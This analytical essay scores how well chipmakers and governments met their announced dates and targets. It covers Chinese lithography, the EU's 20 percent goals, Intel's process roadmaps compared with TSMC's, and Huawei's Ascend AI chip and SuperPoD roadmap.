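In 2020 Chinese media reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main lithography company, would deliver its first 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2021 or 2022. In August 2023 a state newspaper gave a new date, the end of that year. That December one of the company's investors announced that the company had succeeded, then removed the statement.

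Boullenois and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that companies in China were still not producing immersion machines. The slip ratio from mid-2020 to that point is at least 1.9. It is still 1.4 if the withdrawn announcement counts as delivery.

SiCarrier, a toolmaker based in Shenzhen, has since also claimed to have developed a lithography machine for 28-nanometre processes, and it planned an upgraded version by 2026, according to TrendForce. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to SiCarrier. The test is progress, but factories usually need a year or more to get a new lithography machine ready for production. The announcements rarely make clear whether "28 nanometres" describes what the machine can print in one pass or the factory it is meant for.

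The evidence for a Chinese EUV machine comes mainly from a Reuters investigation in December 2025. According to its sources, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine filled almost a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

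This case is unusually clear because there is both a target and a forecast for the same milestone. The later date, 2030, deserves more weight. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001 but did not reach volume production until about 2019. China should be faster because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. But the 2030 date is for working chips, and high-volume production would come later.

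### Eighty percent by 2030

In 2026 thirteen executives from China's chip industry proposed that the country meet 80 percent of its own chip needs by 2030. Gerstl's *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs* also lists two technical goals, a 7-nanometre production line that uses only Chinese equipment and stable production at 14 nanometres. According to Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent*, the group included leaders of SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker NAURA. They presented the plan as support for the government's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which makes chips a priority.

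This target came from company executives, who would receive much of the money if the state adopted it. It is not clearly a national target, although headlines treated it as a new one. The Green Book's 2017 edition had already given the same figure for 2030, up from the 75 percent target set in 2015. The chip industry's leaders have therefore kept the same figure and end date for nine years, even though the industry missed its 2020 milestone.

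TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), which continues IC Insights' series, forecast a Chinese chip market of $183.0 billion for 2025. It forecast that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, would produce $33.6 billion of chips, or 18.4 percent of that market. The share had risen by about 3 percentage points in 11 years and would have to rise by more than 12 points a year to reach 80 percent in 2030.

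TechInsights also expected the market to grow by 8 percent a year, to about $269 billion in 2030. Meeting 80 percent of that would take $215 billion of output, more than six times the 2025 level, or growth of 45 percent a year for five years.

By a more generous measure, Blaugher and colleagues expected China to buy about 30 percent of its chips from local manufacturers by the end of 2025. Reaching 80 percent by 2030 would still require a gain of 10 points a year. Blaugher and colleagues also cite analysts who think China could become self-sufficient in older-generation chips by 2030. If officials announce that they have reached 80 percent, readers will need to know whether the figure covers all chips or only older ones, and whether it measures their number or their value. A country can make most of its chips by number and still import most of them by value, because one advanced processor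 costs as much as thousands of simple controllers.

The technical goals are easier to score, because it is possible to check whether a 7-nanometre line using only Chinese equipment exists. Such a line would require the immersion machines that were still in testing in late 2025. Gerstl names lithography, chip-design software and materials as the main obstacles. The 14-nanometre goal for 2030 seems to repeat one that SMIC met in 2019, so it makes sense only if the executives mean production that no longer depends on foreign suppliers.

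### Europe's 20 percent, twice

In May 2013 Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner for digital policy, launched a strategy to raise Europe's share of world chip production to about 20 percent by 2020, roughly double the level at the time. Officials summed up the plan as 10/100/20, meaning that 10 billion euros of public and private research funding would bring in 100 billion of industrial investment and raise the share to 20 percent.

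Europe's share of global chip production stayed at around 10 percent. Europe's largest chipmakers, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, mostly sell to makers of cars and industrial equipment, who want reliable chips more than dense ones. Few European companies design the phones, computers and AI servers that need the newest processes, so a leading-edge factory in Europe would have had to find most of its customers elsewhere.

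In March 2021 the European Commission again set a target of 20 percent of world production, this time for 2030, and the EU wrote it into law at the end of 2022. Unlike the earlier target, the law refers to "cutting-edge" chips, which the 2021 plan explained as processes below 5 nanometres, aiming at 2. Europe made almost no chips of that kind, so on a strict reading it had to start from near zero, while the Commission's baseline of 10 percent covered chips in general. Anyone judging in 2030 whether Europe met the target will first have to decide whether it covers only cutting-edge chips or all chips.

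The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reviewed the strategy in April 2025 and concluded that Europe was very unlikely to reach its 20 percent target. It cited the Commission's own forecast from July 2024 that the EU's share of the world chip value chain would rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030. The auditors estimated that Europe would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030 to reach the target.

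Limited funding explains much of the gap. The auditors put the expected funding under the European Chips Act, the 2023 law meant to deliver the target, at 86 billion euros up to 2030. The Commission controlled only about 5 percent of that and relied on national governments and companies for the rest. The world's top manufacturers had budgeted 405 billion euros for investment between 2020 and 2023 alone.

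Even the Commission's forecast of 11.7 percent may be too high. It was made two months before Intel postponed its planned factory in Magdeburg, Germany, the largest project the Chips Act was supposed to attract. Intel cancelled the factory in July 2025. TSMC and its partners are building a factory in Dresden for processes between 28 and 12 nanometres. These suit carmakers but do not help meet the target for processes below 5 nanometres.

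By December 2026 the slip ratio for the 2013 promise had reached about 1.8, and it will be at least 2.3 by the end of 2030 if the Commission's forecast is right. Unlike the first target, the second has had a public official forecast alongside it since 2024, and the forecast figure is barely more than half the target. The Commission could publish both because there is no penalty for missing the target, and because companies and national governments are responsible for building most of the factories.

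The law required the Commission to review the target by mid-2026, and in September 2025 all 27 member states signed a declaration calling for a revised Chips Act. A revised target would need its own entry, as the reissued American exascale dates did, and the 2030 promise would still be dated from March 2021.

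## Intel's plans to regain the lead in chip manufacturing

For decades, Intel was the first company to reach each new manufacturing process. It began selling 14-nanometre processors in 2014, but missed its dates for the next two generations by so much that it fell behind TSMC. Intel was short of money when it cancelled its German factory in July 2025, partly because it was spending so much to catch up.

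### The dates Intel missed

Intel's 2012 roadmap slides scheduled 10-nanometre production for 2015. In July 2015 the company's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, delayed the first products to the second half of 2017. Intel later said it had shipped some 10-nanometre processors by the end of 2017, but the only one shoppers could find in 2018 was a low-end laptop chip with its graphics switched off. Intel began shipping in volume in mid-2019, with its Ice Lake laptop processors.

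In May 2019 Intel promised to release the first products from its next-generation 7-nanometre process in 2021. A year later it admitted that it was 12 months behind because a defect left too few usable chips, as Pressman (2020) reported in *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement*. Intel now expected the products in late 2022 or early 2023 and said it might use a competitor's factories. Its shares fell 10 percent that evening. The first processor made on the new process went on sale in December 2023.

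| Process | Promise published | Date promised | Delivered in volume | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 2012 | 2015 | Mid-2019 | About 2 |
| 10 nm | July 2015 | Second half of 2017 | Mid-2019 | 1.6 |
| 7 nm | May 2019 | 2021 | December 2023 | 1.7 |
| 7 nm | July 2020 | Early 2023 at the latest | December 2023 | 1.3 |

Anyone who accepts the few processors of late 2017 as delivery would score the 2015 promise as kept.

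Krzanich conceded in 2018 that Intel had aimed too high with 10 nanometres. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, when a normal generation doubles the number, and to do so without EUV machines. For 7 nanometres Intel returned to an ordinary doubling, adopted EUV and told investors that it had learned its lesson, but the process was still late.

### Five nodes in four years

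Pat Gelsinger took over as chief executive in February 2021 and published a new roadmap that July. Intel (2021) promised a path to "process performance leadership by 2025" through a series of new processes, which Gelsinger soon advertised as "five nodes in four years". The last two, 20A and 18A, were named in angstroms (tenths of a nanometre) and introduced two technologies that Intel calls RibbonFET and PowerVia. In a RibbonFET transistor, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the current's path, which reduces leakage. PowerVia moves the power supply to the back of the wafer, where it no longer competes for space with signal wires.

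The table gives two slip ratios because the plan mostly promised that a process would be "ready", and Intel itself decided when it was. The second ratio measures volume production against the same promised date.

| Process | Promised in July 2021 | Intel's own declaration | Volume production | Ratio, declared | Ratio, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | Products in 2021 | Already in production | 2021 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
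| Intel 4 | Ready in second half of 2022 | Ready, late 2022 | September 2023 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Intel 3 | Ready in second half of 2023 | Ready, late 2023 | June 2024 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20A | Production ramp in 2024 | Cancelled, September 2024 | Never | None | None |
| 18A | "In development for early 2025" | Risk production, April 2025 | Late 2025 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Risk production means manufacturing real designs before a process has passed all its tests. If the cancelled 20A counts as later than the others, the median of the five processes is 1.0 based on Intel's declarations and 1.2 based on volume production. Either would be much better than the company's record with 10 and 7 nanometres.

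The 18A entry makes Intel look better than it should, because "in development for early 2025" is barely a commitment. In February 2022 Intel replaced it with a firmer and earlier target of having 18A ready for manufacturing in the second half of 2024. Volume production scores about 1.3 against that target.

Some products were delayed more than the manufacturing processes were. The 2021 plan listed Granite Rapids, a server processor, for Intel 4 and for shipment in 2023. Intel moved it to the next process and launched it in September 2024, a ratio of actual to planned time of 1.3. Sapphire Rapids, another server processor, was due to enter production on Intel 7 in early 2022. A few customers got early units then, but the general launch was in January 2023.

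### How the renaming changed the count

*Intel's Process Roadmap to 2025* (Cutress, 2021) lists the old and new names of Intel's manufacturing processes. Intel had renamed 10nm Enhanced SuperFin as Intel 7, 7nm as Intel 4, 7nm+ as Intel 3, 5nm as 20A and 5nm+ as 18A. Under the old names, the plan contained two new generations, 7nm and 5nm, and three refinements.

He also published a table of peak transistor densities, which listed Intel at 100.76 million transistors per square millimetre in both the 10-nanometre and 7-nanometre rows. Intel's renaming had moved the same density up one generation. By comparison, Intel's density had risen from 44.67 million to 100.76 million between 14 and 10 nanometres.

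Still, the new name was more accurate than the old one. TSMC's 7-nanometre process had 91.20 million transistors per square millimetre, so Intel's "10 nanometres" was slightly denser despite the larger number in its name. Cutress had urged Intel to change its names, and pointed out that TSMC and Samsung had been giving new numbers to modest improvements for years. Samsung's 6-, 5- and 4-nanometre processes, for example, were all refinements of its 7-nanometre one.

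Renaming nodes makes comparisons between companies fairer, but it makes the number of nodes a less informative measure of one company's progress. Intel could reasonably count five nodes by TSMC's or Samsung's conventions. But a reader in 2021 who expected five steps as large as Intel's earlier ones would have overestimated its progress by a factor of more than two, even if Intel had met every date.

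Critics have their own slogan, "5 Nodes in 16 Years". It sums up a timeline that Chen circulated in *Did Intel just delay their 14A node by a year?*, a post on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. The timeline leaves out the refinements and dates each process by its first main product: 14nm in 2014, 10nm in 2019, Intel 4 in 2023, 18A in 2026 and 14A, the next process, in 2029 or 2030. This slogan exaggerates too, because 14nm was already on sale when the 16 years began, which leaves four steps. The dates are fair, though, and they average about four years a step.

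### Did Intel keep the plan?

Intel says that each process was ready on schedule and that it skipped 20A because 18A was going well enough to replace it. RibbonFET and PowerVia did reach the market in 18A. But Intel was going to use 20A to learn to make them in volume, and Qualcomm, the phone-chip designer, had planned to use that process. Intel instead had TSMC, the company it was trying to overtake, make the main part of the desktop processor intended for 20A. Intel roughly kept its dates for readiness, apart from the cancelled 20A, but reached volume production a few months to a year late.

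Intel did well on specifications by its own measurements. It had promised about 20 percent more performance per watt for Intel 4 and 18 percent for Intel 3, and its engineers later reported gains of that size. The exception was High-NA EUV, a new type of lithography machine that prints finer patterns. Cutress was told that 18A would use it, and Intel said the machine's delays wouldn't matter, but Intel then developed 18A for ordinary EUV machines and left High-NA for 14A.

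The plan contained no volume figures, so Intel's output cannot be checked against it. The first 18A product was Panther Lake, a laptop processor that went on general sale in January 2026. Calcalist's *We are building a new Intel* had said the first shipments would come in late 2025 and an 18A server chip, Clearwater Forest, in the first half of 2026. Intel launched Clearwater Forest in the second quarter. By then outside customers still provided only a small part of the factories' income.

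Intel did narrow its gap with TSMC. Cutress thought that Intel 4 might match TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which had been in volume production since 2020. On that comparison, Intel was about three years behind when Intel 4 reached volume in 2023. Intel's 18A and TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, both reached volume in the last quarter of 2025. However, outside estimates from early 2025 put 18A's density at about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 313 million for N2. That density is closer to TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, though the same estimates rated 18A as faster than N2.

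Whether Intel regained leadership by 2025 therefore depends on the definition. Cutress reported that Intel meant performance per watt and made no commitment when he asked about peak performance. TechInsights' *2026 Compute*, an announcement of its analysis of Panther Lake, describes 18A as returning Intel to "the frontier of logic process technology". That is a favourable judgment from a firm that takes chips apart to study them, but a company can be at the frontier without leading. Intel was first to sell chips with power delivered from the back. It did not have the densest process, the highest yield or the most customers, and most chip designers would have named TSMC as the leader at the end of 2025.

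### TSMC's own dates

A late follower may simply be working in an industry where everyone is late, so TSMC's promises need the same treatment.

| Process | Promise published | Date promised | Volume production declared | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | April 2020 | Second half of 2022 | 29 December 2022 | 1.0 |
| TSMC N2 | April 2022 | 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | 1.0 |
| Intel 18A | February 2022 | Second half of 2024 | Late 2025 | 1.3 |

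In the spring of 2022, the two companies' own schedules put Intel's process up to a year ahead of TSMC's, but both processes arrived in the same quarter.

TSMC's record is less perfect than its ratios suggest. It declared volume production of N3, its 3-nanometre process, two days before the deadline. The first phone with an N3 chip, from Apple, went on sale in September 2023, and TSMC reported its first N3 revenue for that quarter. Counting to the phone's release, the ratio is almost 1.3, so using a company's own declared date makes TSMC look more punctual, as it does Intel with its "ready" dates. TSMC also allowed itself about two and a half years between its 5- and 3-nanometre processes and three between N3 and N2, instead of the usual two.

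TSMC has since had trouble with A16, a process that adds power delivery from the back of the wafer and that it had promised for the second half of 2026. Supply Side AI's newsletter, *The Deep Dive*, reported this year that TSMC was delaying A16 because of limited capacity and the time needed to improve yields. Intel already sells backside power delivery in its 18A process.

TSMC's dates are nevertheless more reliable than Intel's. TSMC makes almost all its chips for other companies, and Apple plans phone launches around its dates, so missing one can lose TSMC a season of a customer's business. For most of this period, Intel's factories mainly made Intel's own processors, so the company could postpone a processor or move it to another process without breaching a contract with an outside customer.

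### Yield and the finance chief's admission

Lip-Bu Tan, who replaced Gelsinger in March 2025, said in February 2026 that 18A yields had been weak when he arrived, and that he had brought in outside experts and worked closely with equipment suppliers. According to Converge Digest, he said yields were now improving by 7 to 8 percent a month, which he described as the industry's best practice.

In June 2026 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told investors, "We tried to do too much at once", according to a news report reposted by Chen (2026). Intel had been pursuing performance and yield together. TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026) adds that the company then switched to fixing performance first and raising yield month by month afterwards.

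Companies seldom volunteer that they overreached, which makes the admission believable. Zinsner also had little to lose by making it, because the decisions dated from Gelsinger's time and the admission supported his message that 18A was a one-off and 14A was on schedule. The claim that 18A was a one-off is hard to accept. Krzanich had explained the 10-nanometre delay in nearly the same way eight years earlier, and Intel's assurance that it had learned from that delay came just before the delay at 7 nanometres.

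The evidence that yield has improved is stronger, although the figures don't agree. On 18 November Tan put 18A yield at 70 percent, but he didn't say which kind of yield he meant, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*. He could have meant the share of dies that pass basic electrical tests, that also reach the intended speed and power, or that Intel can sell (凤凰网, *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期*, 2026). The first is the usual meaning and gives the highest figure. According to LaPedus, in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, John Vinh, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, had estimated months earlier that 18A yield had risen from 65 to 85 percent in a single quarter, compared with 90 percent for TSMC's N2 and 50 to 60 percent for Samsung's equivalent. Unless yield fell over the summer, Vinh either used a different measure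 or was too optimistic.

Die size matters as much as the definition. If 70 percent of 100-square-millimetre dies work and yield falls exponentially with area, about 24 percent of dies four times as large would work ($0.7^4$), and about 6 percent of dies eight times as large, the size of the biggest AI chips. Real figures would be higher, because manufacturers recover many damaged dies by switching off the faulty parts. But without the die size, nobody can work out from Tan's number what yield an outside customer would get.

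Other evidence is consistent with Tan's claim. Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), from July, put 18A output about 25 percent above target and more than 50 percent higher than in the previous quarter, and reported that the cost of the main Panther Lake model had halved since January. TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026) reported that BlueFin Research Partners, an outside firm, found a substantial improvement in yield at about the same time. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the foundry division, which runs Intel's factories, had reduced its quarterly loss from $2.1 billion to $1.9 billion by the autumn. Intel has to report losses in regulatory filings, so they are harder to misrepresent than a yield figure given at a conference, but they also depend on prices and volumes. A shortage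 of processors in 2026 led customers to buy lower-grade parts that Intel might otherwise have struggled to sell, and TechInsights attributed the recovery partly to this and partly to a real improvement in yield.

### Who could punish Intel for a missed date

In 2021 Gelsinger had to persuade several audiences. Congress was deciding whether to subsidise American chip factories, and it passed the law in August 2022. Intel received one of the largest awards under it, up to $7.86 billion, which the government was to pay as the company reached project milestones. Outside chip designers would not consider a manufacturer that was two generations behind with no plan to recover. Shareholders had to accept years of heavy spending. All of them were more likely to support a plan that promised leadership by 2025 than one that promised it by 2028, which gave Intel a clear motive for strategic optimism.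 Nothing public shows that Gelsinger privately expected later dates, and he seems to have believed the plan. Its declared dates also held up too well for it to have been only a sales pitch.

Intel at first faced weak penalties for optimistic forecasts. Shareholders sued after the 7-nanometre announcement of 2020, and again in 2024 over the reporting of foundry losses, but judges dismissed both cases. American securities law protects forecasts that come with adequate warnings, which Intel attaches to its earnings remarks. A false statement about the present carries more legal risk, so a statement that 18A is in volume production deserves more trust than a forecast that 14A will be in volume production in 2028. The subsidy stopped being a check on Intel's promises in August 2025, when the government converted its remaining awards into a stake of about 10 percent in Intel and dropped the project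 milestones.

The real penalty came from the board, which forced Gelsinger out in December 2024, a few months before the plan was due to end. His successor, Tan, had good reason to set dates he could beat, because he could blame any trouble he disclosed early on Gelsinger and take credit for any improvement. OnMSFT quotes him as saying, "My style is under-promise, over-deliver."

Intel now most needs to convince customers, who have been slow to commit. In February 2024 Intel announced that Microsoft would make a chip on 18A, yet Tan called the deal he disclosed in November 2026 the "first customer" for the process. Rojas reports that the unnamed company signed up for 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June, and that Intel hasn't revealed the size of the order. Either the Microsoft agreement never became a firm order or Tan counts customers more strictly than Gelsinger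 did. Outside customers brought in $411 million of the foundry division's $6.7 billion third-quarter revenue, or about 6 percent, according to 中财网's *英特尔18A良率提升成本下降 获微软订单股价反弹* (2026). Nearly all the rest came from other parts of Intel.

### The changing date for 14A

Intel originally planned risk production of 14A for 2027. In February 2026 Tan said risk production would start in 2028 and volume production in 2029, which Chen's post described as a one-year delay. In July he gave new dates of the second half of 2027 for risk production and 2028 for volume production. The new date for risk production only returned Intel to its original plan, although headlines presented the July dates as an acceleration.

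The February and July dates may also describe different things. Tan's July remarks specify risk production "for our internal products". The text that Chen circulated had already suggested that in February Tan might have been talking about outside customers, and being cautious with them. If so, both statements can be true, and Intel will make its own processors on 14A in 2028 and other companies' chips in 2029. The 2028 date would then matter to rivals wondering when Intel will sell better processors, and the 2029 date to companies hoping to have their AI chips made by someone other than TSMC.

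Intel had another reason for caution early in the year. According to Webull, Intel told investors in its first-quarter filing that spending on 14A would depend on winning substantial outside customers. With this warning, Intel protected shareholders' money and also signaled to American chip designers, and to a government that now owned part of the company, that the country's most advanced process might not be built without their help. In July Tan dropped the condition and committed Intel to high-volume production. Demand for processors had risen sharply by then, so the warning was not necessarily a bluff.

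Almost everything known about 14A comes from Intel. In August Zinsner said defects were falling faster than on any process since 22 nanometres, more than a decade ago. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* pointed out that defects can fall quickly and still be high, and that Intel may not count them today as it did in 2010. The one step outsiders can check is the design kit for customers. Intel released version 0.9 in October, as it had promised in July. Blackwood (2026), in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, found no new outside customer for high volumes of 14A in the company's results, and Tesla, which plans to use the process, had not signed a final contract by early December.

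TSMC also expects to start volume production of its competing process, A14, in 2028. Intel's July promise gives it until the end of that year, about 29 months from publication. At the median volume ratio of 1.2 from the 2021 plan, Intel would take about 35 months and start volume production in mid-2029, which matches the year Tan gave in February.

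## Huawei's AI chip roadmap

Unlike Intel, which missed its dates even though it could buy any machine it could afford, Huawei is restricted in what it can buy. The Shenzhen telecoms equipment maker is also China's largest designer of AI chips. The United States put it on the entity list in 2019 and stopped TSMC from supplying it in 2020. Since then Huawei has relied on SMIC and on foreign parts that it stockpiled or obtained through intermediaries.

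For six years Huawei published almost nothing about its plans for Ascend, its line of AI chips. Then, on 18 September 2025, Xu gave dates and specifications for four chips through 2028. TahawulTech's *Huawei details Global AI Computing Roadmap* (2025) noted that the company had never shared long-term chip plans before.

### Four chips in three years

The dates and computing power below come from Xu's speech, and the memory figures for the later chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

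| Chip | Promised for | Eight-bit speed | Four-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 petaflops | 8 petaflops | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

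Nvidia's H100 manages just under 2 petaflops with eight-bit numbers, so the 960 is the first of the four to match it on paper.

The two 950 chips share a processor die but differ in their memory, because a language model answers a question in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and has to fetch its parameters from memory for each piece, so memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory) limits its speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and for training new models.

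Xu promised a new generation every year with double the computing power each time. That rule holds from the 950 onwards, but the step from the 910C to the 950 is harder to defend. The 910C has no eight-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI converts it into H100-equivalents by its sixteen-bit speed. Xu credited a system of 384 910Cs with 300 petaflops, which makes each worth about 0.79 of an H100. The 950 is worth about 0.51, so on this conversion it is weaker than the chip it replaced. Huawei could fairly reply that its own eight-bit format is nearly as accurate as sixteen bits, and that customers increasingly run models in lower-precision formats.

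Xu also announced supernodes, which Huawei calls SuperPoDs. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD would link up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips by the end of 2026, and the Atlas 960 SuperPoD would link 15,488 of the 960 chips a year later. A "SuperCluster" of 64 Atlas 950 SuperPoDs was also due at the end of 2026.

### Why Huawei ended its silence

Xu said Huawei published the roadmap because customers kept asking for it. They had good reason, since software written for Nvidia's chips needs a lot of work before it runs well on Ascend. A company that spends months on that work wants to know that better Ascend chips will follow. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Xu also addressed customers' hesitation to switch when he promised to make most of Huawei's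 AI software open source by the end of 2025.

The speech was also well timed. The day before, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Those companies now needed a domestic supplier that would last. Xu's audience seems to have been relieved by the speech. TMTPOST's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* described people in the hall with tears in their eyes.

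Publishing its roadmap did Huawei little harm with regulators in Washington. Xu named no factory, manufacturing process or memory supplier, so an official looking for the next company to sanction learned nothing useful. China's supercomputing centres stayed silent under similar sanctions, but unlike Huawei, they had no customers to win.

### The dates up to December 2026

All the ratios below count from the speech and use the last day of the promised quarter.

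| Milestone | Promised | Position in early December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | In volume production in Q1 | At most 1.0 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | First cluster running in mid-November | 0.90 |
| 8,192-chip SuperPoD | Q4 2026 | Huawei has shown 1,024 chips | Open |
| 64-pod SuperCluster | Q4 2026 | No sign of one | Open |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | Now Q1 2027 (DT) and Q3 2027 (PR) | 0.67 and 0.89 if kept |
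| 970 | Q4 2028 | Now "2028" | Open |

TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reported in June that Huawei planned to start running the 950DT in its own cloud in August, but nothing public confirms that it did. In September, Huawei said it would open a cloud service based on the "Ascend 950" on 30 September in China and 30 November abroad (TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026)). The overseas service opened on schedule (TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026)). The name "Ascend 950" covers both the 950PR and the 950DT, so that launch doesn't confirm that the 950DT is in use.

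The clearest evidence on the 950DT itself comes from ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which relays the *South China Morning Post*. A data centre in southern China, built for foreign customers, started up in mid-November with what the report calls the first cluster of 950DT chips. Huawei met its original deadline with about six weeks to spare. If that cluster was the first, Huawei missed its accelerated August deadline, taking about 1.9 times as long as promised, counted from June, though the promised period was under three months.

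The miss, if it was one, is a reason to be cautious about the new date that Huawei gave for the 960DT in September. According to 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, David Wang said that development had gone better than expected and that the 960DT would be "ready" in the first quarter of 2027, whereas Xu had promised that the 960 would be "available". According to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, supernodes built on the 960 will go on sale later, with the air-cooled version due in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth. Customers who want a complete system, which is how Huawei prefers to sell its computing power, will therefore get it three months ahead of the old schedule at best.

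The earlier date for the chip is still believable. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 and the 960 on the same process, so Huawei wouldn't have to wait for a new one.

### The shrinking SuperPoD

Xu was "pretty confident" that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would remain the world's most powerful for several years. Huawei first displayed it publicly at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, as *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) had announced. That machine had 1,024 chips. Huawei planned to demonstrate one of the same size in October, according to *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026).

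Scaling from 1,024 chips to the full 8,192 is the difficult part. Epoch AI describes the design as a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a block of 1,024, and another layer of switches joining eight blocks. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can send data to every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's design can't do that across 8,192 chips, so distant chips have to share connections that may be congested. A working block of 1,024 doesn't test the top layer of switches. Huawei also hasn't published figures for how well the whole system performs when half of it sends data to the other half.

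Huawei has until 31 December to deliver a full SuperPoD. The data centre that opened in November probably doesn't contain one. The project cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs around $20,000. At that price, the entire budget, including the building, would pay for 7,500 chips.

Huawei has already scaled back its next system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD. In the 2025 plan it had 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops of eight-bit computing power, but the 960 supernode that Wang presented has 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops. (Eight-bit exaflops are much easier to reach than the 64-bit ones in the supercomputer race.) Each chip still does about 2 petaflops, but the system has nearly three-quarters less computing power because it has fewer chips. Xu had promised the same 8 exaflops from the Atlas 950 SuperPoD a year earlier.

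The smaller machine may well be the better product. Wang said new optical parts, which turn electrical signals into light beside the chips, let Huawei replace 48,000 plug-in modules with 5,500 units and save more than 550 kilowatts. A system with fewer parts breaks down less often, and Wang claimed the change doubles the time between failures. But anyone who judged the roadmap only by its dates would have recorded good news in September and missed the reduction in the machine's size.

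The SuperCluster is the only milestone in the plan that implies a quantity of chips. It consists of 64 full SuperPoDs, which together need 524,288 of the 950DT. Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip is 320,000. At that output, Huawei couldn't deliver a full SuperCluster in 2026, though customers may be able to order one.

### Memory that may not be HBM

The 950PR's memory has the capacity and bandwidth that Xu announced, but his description of it as "our proprietary, low-cost HBM" looks doubtful. Epoch AI thinks the chip probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory found in phones. HBM has to sit right against the processor, and in a purported photograph of the 950PR the memory modules are too far away for that. The bandwidth is also consistent with LPDDR, at half that of the 910C, which used real HBM from Korea. The Chinese memory maker CXMT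 may instead have designed a custom hybrid for Huawei.

Splitting the 950 into two chips was a sensible choice. At the start of 2026 CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM, and slow memory affects prefill less than other workloads. The split meant Huawei could ship large numbers of chips without using up its scarcest component. The 950PR would be a poor fit for a buyer who took "HBM" literally and wanted to train models on it.

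Xu promised 144 gigabytes of memory for the 950DT. Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version with the same bandwidth. Based on the memory stacks that Chinese suppliers can make, Epoch AI assumes that all 950DT chips shipping in 2026 are the smaller version, but nobody has published a teardown that confirms or refutes this. If the assumption is right, the first chips delivered have two-thirds of the announced memory. A given number of them could then hold only smaller models, though each chip would read its memory just as fast.

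On paper, the 960's specification has held up or improved so far. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT with the same 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth as the 2025 plan. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* that the 960PR's four-bit performance is double what people had expected.

### How many chips

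The volume score depends on outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Even if all of Huawei's chips had been 910Cs, they would have amounted to about 630,000 H100-equivalents. For 2026, the estimates are 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's total is 880,000, a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

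Epoch AI built the Huawei figure from the memory available for each kind of chip. The last column applies the conversion rates above.

| Chip, 2026 | Units | Source of the memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

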